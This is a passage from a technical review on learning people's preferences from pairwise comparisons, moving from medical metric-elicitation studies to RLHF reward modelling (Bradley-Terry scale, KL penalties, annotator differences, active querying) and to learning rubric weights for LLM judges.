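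Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar pattern in a larger group. Their 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated questions between 6 and 20% of the time on average, more often when the question involved more trade-offs. These rates may understate how often people in general change their answers, since two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks left before the third session.

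This is awkward for a binary search, which is designed to move towards close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult questions are the most informative about a person's weights but also the ones she answers least reliably. They consider a single session adequate when 80 to 90% stability is enough, and recommend repeating questions on other days when the stakes are higher.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people on about 73%. This comparison understates how distinctive people are, because the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more random error than the models of different people, which used all their sessions. Even for a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on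 only 89% of pairs. A shared metric may be nearly as good as a personal one if people differ from each other only slightly more than they differ from themselves.

### Preferences that form during the questions

Some changes in people's answers come from reconsidering what matters rather than from mistakes. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether something mattered while explaining their reasons. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it was a sign of quality of life. If people work out their weights as they go, the assumption that the oracle has a fixed metric from the first question is false. Similar changes occur when people judge AI-written text.

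The five-session study shows how hard such changes are to interpret. About half the participants, those who answered the fixed questions most consistently, came to rely on fewer patient features over time. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations. People may have tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have found out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are. The choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

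Changing preferences are a particular problem for methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose preferences changed after the first few questions. With few features, one adaptive method recovered quickly and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they still relied on obsolete answers. The published binary search is even more vulnerable to such changes because it never revisits earlier answers.

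It would therefore make sense to let people practise on real comparisons before the search starts and to discard those answers. The practice phase in Ali and colleagues' study mainly taught people to read the charts. After the search, the learner could show the participant two classifiers that her early and late answers rank differently and ask which ranking she stands by. Neither step requires her to know her weights in advance. For a decision about other people's health, weights she has thought about may be better than her first reaction.

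### Judgements that are not weighted sums

Half of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any children to support, but not how many. Others ignored a two-year difference in waiting time but not a larger one, or counted children only if the patient was young. A weighted sum cannot represent any of these rules exactly. A doctor might likewise reject any classifier that finds less than 90% of cancers, however few false alarms it raises.

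Yet when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights to features was closest to how they decided. Like the participants in the cancer study, they could rank the features but could not give precise weights.

The prediction tests suggest that a weighted sum is often a decent approximation. In the heart study, it predicted about 80% of the clear choices. Even a perfect model of a person's preferences would miss some answers, because people contradict themselves. If participants in the heart study did this as often as people did on the controversial kidney questions, a perfect model would predict around 87% of the choices. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures leave only moderate room for non-linear rules to improve the predictions.

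A metric that predicts a user's answers accurately on average can still miss an important rule. If only a few of the test questions involve a classifier below the doctor's 90% limit, a linear metric that ignores the limit can predict most of her answers and then recommend a classifier she would never accept. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, choosing the questions adaptively was no better than choosing them at random when the assumed form was badly wrong. A learner who suspects a limit should test for it directly with a few questions on either side of it.

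### Framing and fatigue

The wording of a study can create the preferences it is meant to measure. The interviewers told participants, as background, that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four people then counted waiting time only once it was in that range. In the heart study, the yearly totals beside the percentages showed that one option offered 692 fewer deaths and 2,447 more years of life. Such totals make the figures easier to grasp, but they could also draw attention to whichever objective has the largest number.

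Studies also differ in the role they ask participants to take. Ali and colleagues asked people which system they would want their doctor to use, while Johnston and colleagues asked them to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020. A person may accept more false alarms as a patient than as the manager who pays for the follow-up tests. Researchers usually shuffle the order of options and features, which removes bias from ordering but not from layout or role. They could test for these effects directly by giving random halves of the participants different layouts or roles and comparing the recovered weights.

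Evidence on fatigue is mixed. After a few rounds, Ali and colleagues' participants stopped looking at the bar charts and used only the flow charts. In the heart study, 22 of the 48 people who began did not finish. But people kept giving slow, uncertain answers to hard questions through ten kidney sessions, which suggests they were not rushing. The searches for fairness metrics, which need at least 568 comparisons, clearly seem too long for one person to finish in one sitting. Methods that ask for one comparison per round are closer to what volunteers have tolerated so far.

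### Choosing the oracle and combining several

None of these studies recruited mainly from the people who make such decisions or bear their consequences. The COVID-19 study came closest, with 49% of its participants working in healthcare, although 78% were under 40 and 82% were white. The choice of oracle can affect the result. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different organ allocation policies, and other work in which kidney specialists put medical factors first and wanted policymakers to deal with the social ones.

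Doctors know more than patients about the consequences of a diagnostic error, although patients are the ones who live with them. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study asked to be told about the financial and emotional effects of a wrong diagnosis before they had to choose. One reasonable approach is for experts to supply this information and for the people affected to make the comparisons.

Whether to combine several people's metrics depends on the use. A decision aid for one doctor should follow her own weights, or those of the people she is accountable to. A hospital or a national transplant system needs one policy, so someone has to choose a rule for combining people's weights. Zilberstein and colleagues use the mean, which can hide disagreement. The weights on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few people must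 have cared about this group a great deal and most very little. A participant can also raise the mean weight on an objective by overstating her preference for it. Zilberstein and colleagues mention rules that resist such overstatement as an option for later work.

A majority vote on individual questions is not a safe alternative. On one of the controversial kidney questions, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient, while individuals departed from their own usual answer 13.6% of the time, so repeating the survey could easily produce the opposite majority.

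Before settling on a rule, a hospital can rank the available classifiers under each person's metric to check whether the disagreement affects its decision. In the first section's example, classifier A is better than B if one missed cancer is worse than nine false alarms. Of Ali and colleagues' ten participants, the eight with ratios between 1.8 and 7 would choose B, and the two with a ratio of 31 would choose A. Averaging the ten weights gives a ratio of about 5, which favors B. If the choice were between B and a classifier that found one more cancer for each extra false alarm, all ten would agree, and the hospital would not need to combine their metrics.

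## How reward models face the same question of scale

Developers of AI chatbots also learn an objective from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

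Suppose the clinic uses a language model to write letters explaining scan results to patients. An annotator comparing two letters about the same scan has a task similar to that of a doctor comparing two classifiers, but the methods differ in several ways.

| | Metric elicitation | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Two classifiers' rates over all patients | Two responses to one prompt |
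| Who chooses the pairs | The learner, using earlier answers | Usually the developer, in advance, from responses a model has written |
| Assumed objective | A linear or quadratic function of known rates | Usually a neural network that reads the prompt and response |
| Assumed mistakes | Only when two scores differ by less than a margin | Possible for any pair, but rarer as the gap in reward grows |
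| What unlimited answers determine | The direction of the weights | Reward differences within a prompt, in units of the annotators' noise |
| Error after n answers, if the assumptions hold | Halves every few questions, down to a limit set by the margin | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |

The difference in the first row limits what each method can express. A metric covers a classifier's whole record, so it can penalise a gap in miss rates between age groups. A reward model scores one response at a time, so its score for a single letter cannot express a preference about that gap. But the annotator can judge the wording of a letter, which a list of rates leaves out.

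### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap into a choice probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that σ is one of several possible link functions, as functions that do this are called. The logistic link corresponds to random noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail.

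Randomness in annotators' choices makes it possible to measure the scale of the rewards. Suppose annotators prefer a plainly worded letter to a technical one 73% of the time. The gap in reward between the two letters is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Doubling every reward would predict a rate of 88%, which enough answers would rule out. If annotators always chose the letter with the higher reward, their answers would be the same under both sets of rewards, so the scale could not be measured.

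Choices between two responses measure the reward only relative to the noise. If τ is the noise level, the probability of choosing the first response is σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ), which stays the same when the rewards and τ are both doubled. The usual formula sets τ to 1, a convention like scaling a metric's weights to length one. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) learn τ along with the weights on several rewards, so they require the weights to sum to 1. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the limit on how much a model can gain from a fixed number of comparisons also depends on a ratio, the noise divided by the spread of the true rewards.

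If annotators always agree, the best-fitting rewards grow without limit, because scaling them up always brings the predicted probabilities closer to 100% and improves the fit. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that prevents this for a fixed list of items, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other (the comparison graph is "strongly connected"). In practice, annotators often judge each pair of responses only once. The scale then depends on conflicting answers about similar pairs and on when the developer stops training the reward model.

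Some pairs are much more informative about the scale than others. When two responses have equal rewards, annotators choose each one 50% of the time at any scale. When the rewards are far apart, choice rates such as 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart with few answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative reward gap is about 2.4, where annotators choose the better response 92% of the time. Even with such pairs, it takes about 230 independent answers to measure the scale with a standard error of 10%.

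### A constant for each prompt

Adding 5 to the reward of every letter about one scan leaves the gaps between those letters unchanged, so comparisons within prompts leave an unknown constant for each prompt. A neural network does assign definite values to these constants, but they come from how it generalises, not from the annotators' choices. This would matter if the clinic asked a doctor to check every letter with a reward below 0.

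Researchers have proposed several ways to fix the constants:

- Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, let annotators compare responses to different prompts. If such comparisons link all the prompts, only one overall constant is left.
- *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using the response "I don't know" as a reference point for each prompt.
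- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds.

The third method's reward model learns a separate noise level for each response, because annotators may agree about one letter and disagree about another. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the scale. The method sets the scale by fixing the two thresholds, for example "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of annotators would call a letter acceptable and 50% would call it excellent, then under the Gaussian model its average reward is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The method therefore relies on annotators using the two labels consistently.

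### What choices and demonstrations determine

Skalse and colleagues prove more general results for agents that act over many steps, such as robots. If people choose with logistic noise of a known strength, comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This includes the constant, because some comparisons are between a single step and an empty stretch, whose reward is zero. If people compare only complete runs from the starting point, the learner can shift reward between earlier and later steps without changing any choice probability.

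Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones in this theory. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with each pair compared many times. Real annotators are unlikely to follow the assumed noise model exactly. The strength of the noise must also be known, because otherwise the overall scale again can't be recovered.

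Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In course slides, Koyejo describes it as a generalisation of elicitation for rewards that carry over between settings. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, her behaviour reveals only which actions are best in each situation. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians might value their safety twice as much as her own time or a thousand times as much. Skalse and colleagues show that her behaviour also reveals the scale if she chooses worse actions with a probability that depends on how much worse they are, and the noise level is again known. Even then, some ways of moving reward between steps would leave her behaviour unchanged, so it can't distinguish between them.

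### Why the scale matters in training

Training only for reward could produce a model that writes strange text that scores well. RLHF therefore penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the response probabilities have changed.

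Let π_ref(y | x) be the reference model's probability of writing y, and π(y | x) the new model's. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. This requires r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) to be the same for every response to a prompt. Rearranging gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The unknown constant for each prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every response's term by the same number.

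Suppose the reference model writes the plain letter 10% of the time and the technical letter 90% of the time. Careful annotators prefer the plain letter 90% of the time, so the learned reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the plain letter by exp(2.2/0.5), or about 81. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, so the trained model writes the plain letter 90% of the time.

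Now suppose the annotators rush and their noise level doubles. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, this is equivalent to halving every gap in reward, and their accuracy on a pair they used to judge correctly 90% of the time falls to 75%. The learned gap is now ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Annotators | Learned gap | β | Plain letters after training |
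|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.2 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Hurried | 1.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Hurried | 1.1 | 0.25 | 90% |

The patients' preferences are the same in every row, but the hurried annotators' answers make the reward smaller, so the penalty keeps the model closer to its original behavior. This can be reasonable when data are scarce, because noisier answers are weaker evidence, but it also happens with unlimited data, when no uncertainty about the patients' preferences is left.

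A value of β therefore has no meaning without the scale of the reward. *IncentRL* (2026) notes that, for a related penalty, β = 1 is not a universal balance between the two goals. Standardising the rewards doesn't remove the problem. Dividing them by their standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying β by s, so a developer would also need to divide β by s to keep the same trained model.

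Developers often test a reward model by measuring the share of new pairs it orders correctly. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves this accuracy unchanged, so the test can miss an error in scale. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often annotators agree with it would be more informative. If the model predicts 90% agreement for a set of pairs and annotators agree on only 75%, its reward gaps are about twice as large as they should be for those annotators.

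*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Order is enough if a system writes several responses and shows the user the one with the highest reward, but in training with a fixed penalty, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter because they determine how often the trained model writes each response.

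### Fixing the divergence instead of β

Developers can remove the dependence on overall scale by limiting the KL divergence. In the example, moving from 10% to 90% plain letters requires a divergence of about 1.76. If that is the limit, the careful and the hurried annotators' rewards both lead to 90% plain letters, because the optimiser adjusts β until the divergence reaches the limit. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves in general that multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the best policy under a fixed limit. Under such a limit, the direction-only results of metric elicitation are therefore sufficient for training too.

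A fixed limit corrects only for a factor that is the same everywhere. Suppose annotators almost always notice a rude tone but often overlook a medical error. Their choices look noisier when letters differ in accuracy, so the reward model gives accuracy too little weight relative to tone. No single value of β can correct this, because the noise has changed the direction of the weights as well as their length. In metric elicitation, the person sees precomputed error rates, so she does not have to spot each error herself.

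### Annotators who differ in care

Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. If one annotator chooses the plain letter 90% of the time and another chooses it 75% of the time, reward models fitted separately to each annotator would show twice as large a reward gap for the first. She may care twice as much, or she may read more carefully, and the choices are consistent with both explanations.

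A single model fitted to both annotators is also slightly wrong, because pooling makes large differences look smaller than they are. The annotators' pooled rate is 82.5%, which gives a gap of 1.55. For a pair of letters whose true gap is twice as large, their rates would be 98.8% and 90%, which give a pooled gap of 2.82, only 1.8 times the first.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that all annotators share one reward but differ in how closely they follow it. Its model multiplies the reward by a rationality scale that depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or education. Doubling the scale and halving the reward would fit the data equally well, so the paper fixes part of the scale in advance. For example, the scale might be 1 + γ × (years of experience), which sets the unit by giving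 an annotator with no experience a scale of 1. The scale can be negative for annotators who tend to choose worse responses.

To separate care from strength of preference, this method assumes that all annotators share one reward and differ only in how carefully they read the letters. If experienced annotators also want different things from the letters, the shared reward cannot represent that difference.

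### Annotators who want different things

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences among annotators can bias the reward and produce a model that suits its intended users poorly. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several groups of annotators, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and lets the mix of groups vary with the prompt.

Choices between two responses may not reveal that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. If half the annotators strongly prefer plain letters and half strongly prefer technical ones, each kind is chosen 50% of the time overall, the same as if nobody cared. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed population, and that learners need rankings of at least three responses.

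Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can harm users. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that everyone chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness, which is 1/τ in the notation used here. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

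Suppose the sharpness is 5. A fifth of patients value a detailed letter at 1 and a short one at 0, while the rest value a short letter at 0.1 and a detailed one at 0. The detailed letter has an average utility of 0.20 and the short one 0.08. Patients in the minority choose the detailed letter 99% of the time and the others choose it 38% of the time, so the overall rate is 50%. The minority's preference is ten times as strong but moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out.

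With one detailed letter and many versions of the short one, people would split evenly on every pair, and a learner could find the detailed letter only by luck. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that when each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half the sharpness, or 2.5 at a sharpness of 5. This limit holds however many people answer. Asking each person several questions could help, because the answers show which preferences go together.

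RLHF can do much worse than this bound when it has to stay close to a reference model. An example involves three letters and a population in which 3% of patients are clinicians.

| Letter | Value to clinicians (3%) | Value to others (97%) | Average utility | Wins against the full letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Technical | 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Full | 0 | 1 | 0.970 | |

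In direct comparisons, the short letter beats the technical one 71% of the time. But if the full letter appears in the data more than about 110 times as often as either of the others, nearly all comparisons involve it, and the reward model ranks the technical letter above the short one. This reversed ranking is harmless if the trained model can write the full letter. But if the reference model almost never writes it, the penalty keeps it rare, and training can move the model from the short letter to the technical one, whose average utility is less than a sixth as high.

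Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with the sharpness. Their example depends on annotators comparing responses very different from those the reference model writes, and they leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match. They also analyse Nash learning, which uses no reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy within the same divergence limit. Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the lower bound, whatever pairs the annotators see.

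These are worst cases, so they do not show how much deployed chatbots lose. The averages also assume that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Comparisons alone cannot test that assumption, just as they cannot show whether one doctor cares more than another about both kinds of error.

### When the choice model is wrong

The logistic curve may be wrong. Annotators may miss small differences yet be almost certain about large ones. Kallus simulates this with the average of two logistic curves, shifted by equal amounts in opposite directions. At his largest shift, simulated annotators prefer the higher-reward response 51% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5 and 94% of the time when it is 2. A learner who assumes a single logistic curve would conclude that the second gap is 78 times as large as the first, instead of four times.

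Kallus shows that a learner who doesn't know the curve can still recover the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt, provided the responses are varied enough. This is possible because gaps in reward add up. If annotators prefer A to B as often as B to C, the two gaps must be equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. Chains of such comparisons determine the relative sizes of all the gaps. This approach requires the curve to be the same for every prompt and pair, so it would not help with annotators who notice tone more easily than medical errors.

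His experiments compare direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that assumes a logistic curve, with three methods that do not fix the curve in advance. DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the choices, so it needs no separate reward model.

Kallus ran the synthetic experiment 1,000 times, each with 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions and a divergence limit of 0.2. All the methods did well when the logistic curve was correct. DPO became worse as the shift grew, while a method that estimates the curve from the data did best throughout. One of the three alternatives needs no curve because its only objective is to rank the compared pairs correctly. However, its training replaces the exact count of ranking errors with a smooth logistic loss, and it also became worse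 at large shifts.

A second experiment showed a similar pattern after training Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on choices for 5,000 prompts. A reward model simulated the annotators' choices, and the experiment had only four repetitions. The results show that a wrong curve can harm training, but they don't measure how far real annotators depart from the logistic curve.

Another approach is to influence people to choose in the way the preference model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether this works by measuring how well the model predicts the choices of influenced and uninfluenced people. Because rescaling a reward changes the choice probabilities the model predicts, the researchers had to repeat the test over a range of scales.

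### Choosing the questions

Active reward learning is closest to metric elicitation because the learner chooses which pairs the person compares. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated driving. The learner constructs two complete trajectories for a car among other vehicles, and a person chooses the better one. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the unknown weights play the same role as the weights of a linear metric. The method, volume removal, picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. It needed fewer questions than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions.

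Volume removal looks for questions where the learner considers both answers equally likely. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that showing the same trajectory twice therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the question is useless. The method also favours pairs that people can barely tell apart. If a car's ideal merging speed could be anywhere from 20 to 30 mph, splitting the range in half could mean asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

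Bıyık and colleagues propose maximising information gain instead, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's expected uncertainty. A question that shows the same trajectory twice then scores zero. For merging speeds, a question comparing 22 and 28 mph has the same midpoint as one comparing 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but most people could answer the first with more confidence. The symmetric questions for linear metrics work in the same way. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which ends the session when no remaining question is worth the effort of answering. They prove that a learner that also has demonstrations should use them first, because demonstrations make the later questions more precise. Simulations and two user studies with a robot arm supported this combination of demonstrations and questions.

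Language models have no short list of agreed features. Shen, Sun and Ton use the output of the neural network's second-to-last layer as features and treat the final layer as a linear Bradley-Terry model. If Δ is the difference between two responses' features and p is the predicted chance that the first wins, one comparison contributes

ΔΔᵀ p(1 − p)

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine the weights. The contribution is large when the responses differ a lot in their features but the outcome is still uncertain. Good pairs therefore have moderate gaps in reward. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight rules for choosing pairs on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information performed best and were stable across set-ups.

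### Do the elicitation guarantees carry over?

The argument that they do is simple. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, just as a linear metric is a weighted sum of rates, so the same search methods should find the direction of d reward weights in about d log(1/ε) questions. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows.
2. The learner can construct pairs with the feature differences that the search calls for.
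3. Annotators make mistakes only on close calls.
4. The application needs only the direction of the weights.

In the driving simulations, the reward is linear by design and the learner can construct its own trajectories. With letters, the learner can choose only from those a model has already written. The search may require a letter slightly plainer and slightly less accurate than another, and the pool may not contain one. Metric elicitation solves this problem by using a ball of achievable rate vectors, in which every point corresponds to a classifier, but no similar result guarantees that a letter exists for every combination of features.

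The number of questions depends most on the assumption about mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators can be wrong about any pair, and the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the two responses get closer in reward. If no two responses differ by more than D in their features, one comparison adds at most D²/4 to the Fisher information in any direction. The standard error after n comparisons is then at least about 2/(D√n), so ten times the accuracy requires about 100 times as many answers. Choosing good pairs can reduce the number of answers by a constant factor but can't change this rate. In the two-class search with error-free answers, the same gain in accuracy took only about 13 more questions.

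Shen, Wu and colleagues come closest to eliciting a metric for a language model. They start with several copies of a model, each trained to maximise one known reward, and combine them with weights inferred from a user's comparisons. With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the combined model beat an equally weighted one in 91.7% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports (29 rewards), 77.1% for image captions (21 rewards) and 64.3% for stories (16 rewards). The language model that simulated each user also judged the results, so these figures show that the method can follow a consistent judge, but real users may be less consistent.

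*The Missing Coefficients* also reports 90% intervals for the weights, scaled by the noise level. These intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. They are therefore well calibrated when the assumed model is correct, but they may still be wide. Ten answers cannot determine 16 or more weights, so much of the estimate still comes from the starting assumption that all rewards matter equally. The paper also warns that even accurate weights do not guarantee the intended trade-offs, because mixing the parameters of several models does not mix their behaviour in the same proportions.

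If the reward is a neural network, there is no fixed direction to recover, because the features change during training and two networks with quite different weights can rank responses the same way. Developers can check only whether the scores are right. With elicited metrics, score errors of at most η make the final choice at most 2η worse. The same applies to rewards, but the error must be at most η for every response the trained model might write, including responses unlike any that annotators compared. Training also makes high-scoring responses more likely, including some that score highly only because the reward model overestimates them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves bounds on how many comparisons a reward model needs, but leaves open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

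## Learning evaluation criteria for language models from comparisons

Developers can avoid the opacity of a neural reward model by judging text against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. For the clinic's letters about scan results, the rubric might cover accuracy, plain language and kindness. A second language model, the judge, marks each letter on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the marks gives the letter's score. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the score of response y to prompt x as

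s(x, y) = Σ wₖ v(x, y, cₖ),

where v is 1 if the response meets criterion cₖ and 0 if it does not. The weights wₖ are not negative and sum to 1.

This is a linear metric with marks in place of rates, so error-free choices between letters can again reveal at most the direction of the weights. But text has no fixed list of criteria, so somebody must find them before they can be weighed. This difficulty doesn't arise with a two-class classifier, which always has a cancer rate and a healthy rate for the doctor to weigh.

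The marks are also less trustworthy than error rates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion but left the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but this happened in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Even so, a mark labelled "accuracy" may largely reflect the judge's general impression of the letter.

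### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose the clinic has settled on its three criteria and the judge marks each letter out of 5 on each one. Let a, p and k be an annotator's weights on accuracy, plain language and kindness. She makes three choices between letters, with each letter's marks listed in that order.

| Chosen letter | Rejected letter | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 3) | (4, 2, 3) | a < 2p |
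| (4, 3, 3) | (3, 4, 3) | a > p |
| (3, 4, 3) | (3, 3, 5) | k < p/2 |

In the first row, she gives up one mark of accuracy for two marks of plain language, so accuracy counts less than twice as much as plain language. If her answers are correct and the weights sum to 1, the weight is between 0.40 and 0.67 for accuracy, between 0.29 and 0.50 for plain language, and at most 0.20 for kindness. Only about 5% of the sets of weights possible at the start still fit her answers.

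These answers already determine which letter wins in some new pairs. A letter that is two marks more accurate than another and two marks less plain must win, since a > p. If it is three marks less plain, it wins only when a > 1.5p. Her answers don't settle whether this is true, so that pair would make a good next question.

Annotators make mistakes, so developers usually fit the weights statistically. They subtract one answer's marks from the other's, find the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model, and test the weights on choices they set aside.

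A short list of named criteria helps predict a person's choices when there are only a few earlier choices to learn from. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each side of many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions. They matched each dimension to a direction in the 4,096 numbers that another model used to represent an option. They then had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose films, with 20 choices each. Among those who only made choices, weights on the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The names explain only part of this gain, since the ten unnamed directions in which the options varied most did as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

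### Writing criteria from pairs of answers

The easiest way to get a rubric is to ask a language model to write one from the prompt, but this can be worse than using no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested it on about 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-4o agreed with 67.1% of the choices without a rubric and only 55.2% with one written from the prompt alone.

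*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) plausibly argues that a model asked for criteria describes a good answer in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", which two decent answers both satisfy. Useful criteria have to separate answers that are close in quality, so it is better to show the model two answers, tell it which one a person chose, and ask what distinguishes them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) adds a filter that keeps a rubric only if judging by it reproduces the person's choice.

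Sun and colleagues combine the writing of criteria with the fitting of weights. They started from about 36,600 pairs of answers with a recorded preference and repeated these steps for three rounds:

1. A language model proposes criteria that separate the chosen answer from the rejected one, and the system merges duplicates into a shared bank.
2. A judge compares the two answers on each criterion.
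3. The system fits a weight for each criterion, along with a selector that picks the criteria relevant to each prompt.
4. It finds the pairs that the current weights get wrong or only narrowly right, and a model writes further inferior answers that are hard to tell from the chosen ones.
5. These hard pairs supply new criteria, and the system drops criteria that are redundant or rarely useful.

For a new prompt, the selector chooses six criteria before the judge sees any answer. The score depends on the product of a criterion's weight and the share the selector gives it, so the weight alone does not measure importance.

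They tested the result on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs with human-written criteria. Every row below uses the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge.

| Criteria given to the judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt | 59.0% |
| Learned from preference pairs | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1% |

The learned criteria nearly matched the human ones overall but did worse on safety questions (83.8% against 92.5%), where the deciding consideration may be rare in the training pairs.

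Finding the right criteria seems to matter much more than weighting them. Yang and colleagues also compared nine ways of setting the weights on RubricBench, using its human-written criteria and a different judge. They held the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Equal weights gave 77.1% and the best method gave 79.5%, a gain of 2.4 points. In the other experiment, replacing the judge's own criteria with human ones gained 24 points.

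Criteria can also be learned from ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines criteria generated by a language model with published metrics from a library of 48, and uses regression to fit their weights to people's ratings. Accuracy levelled off after about 80 ratings. The next table compares AutoMetrics with a language-model judge that received only the original instructions for human raters. Both used Qwen3-32B, and the figures are Kendall's tau with the human ratings.

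| Task | Judge alone | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Sentence simplification | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 |

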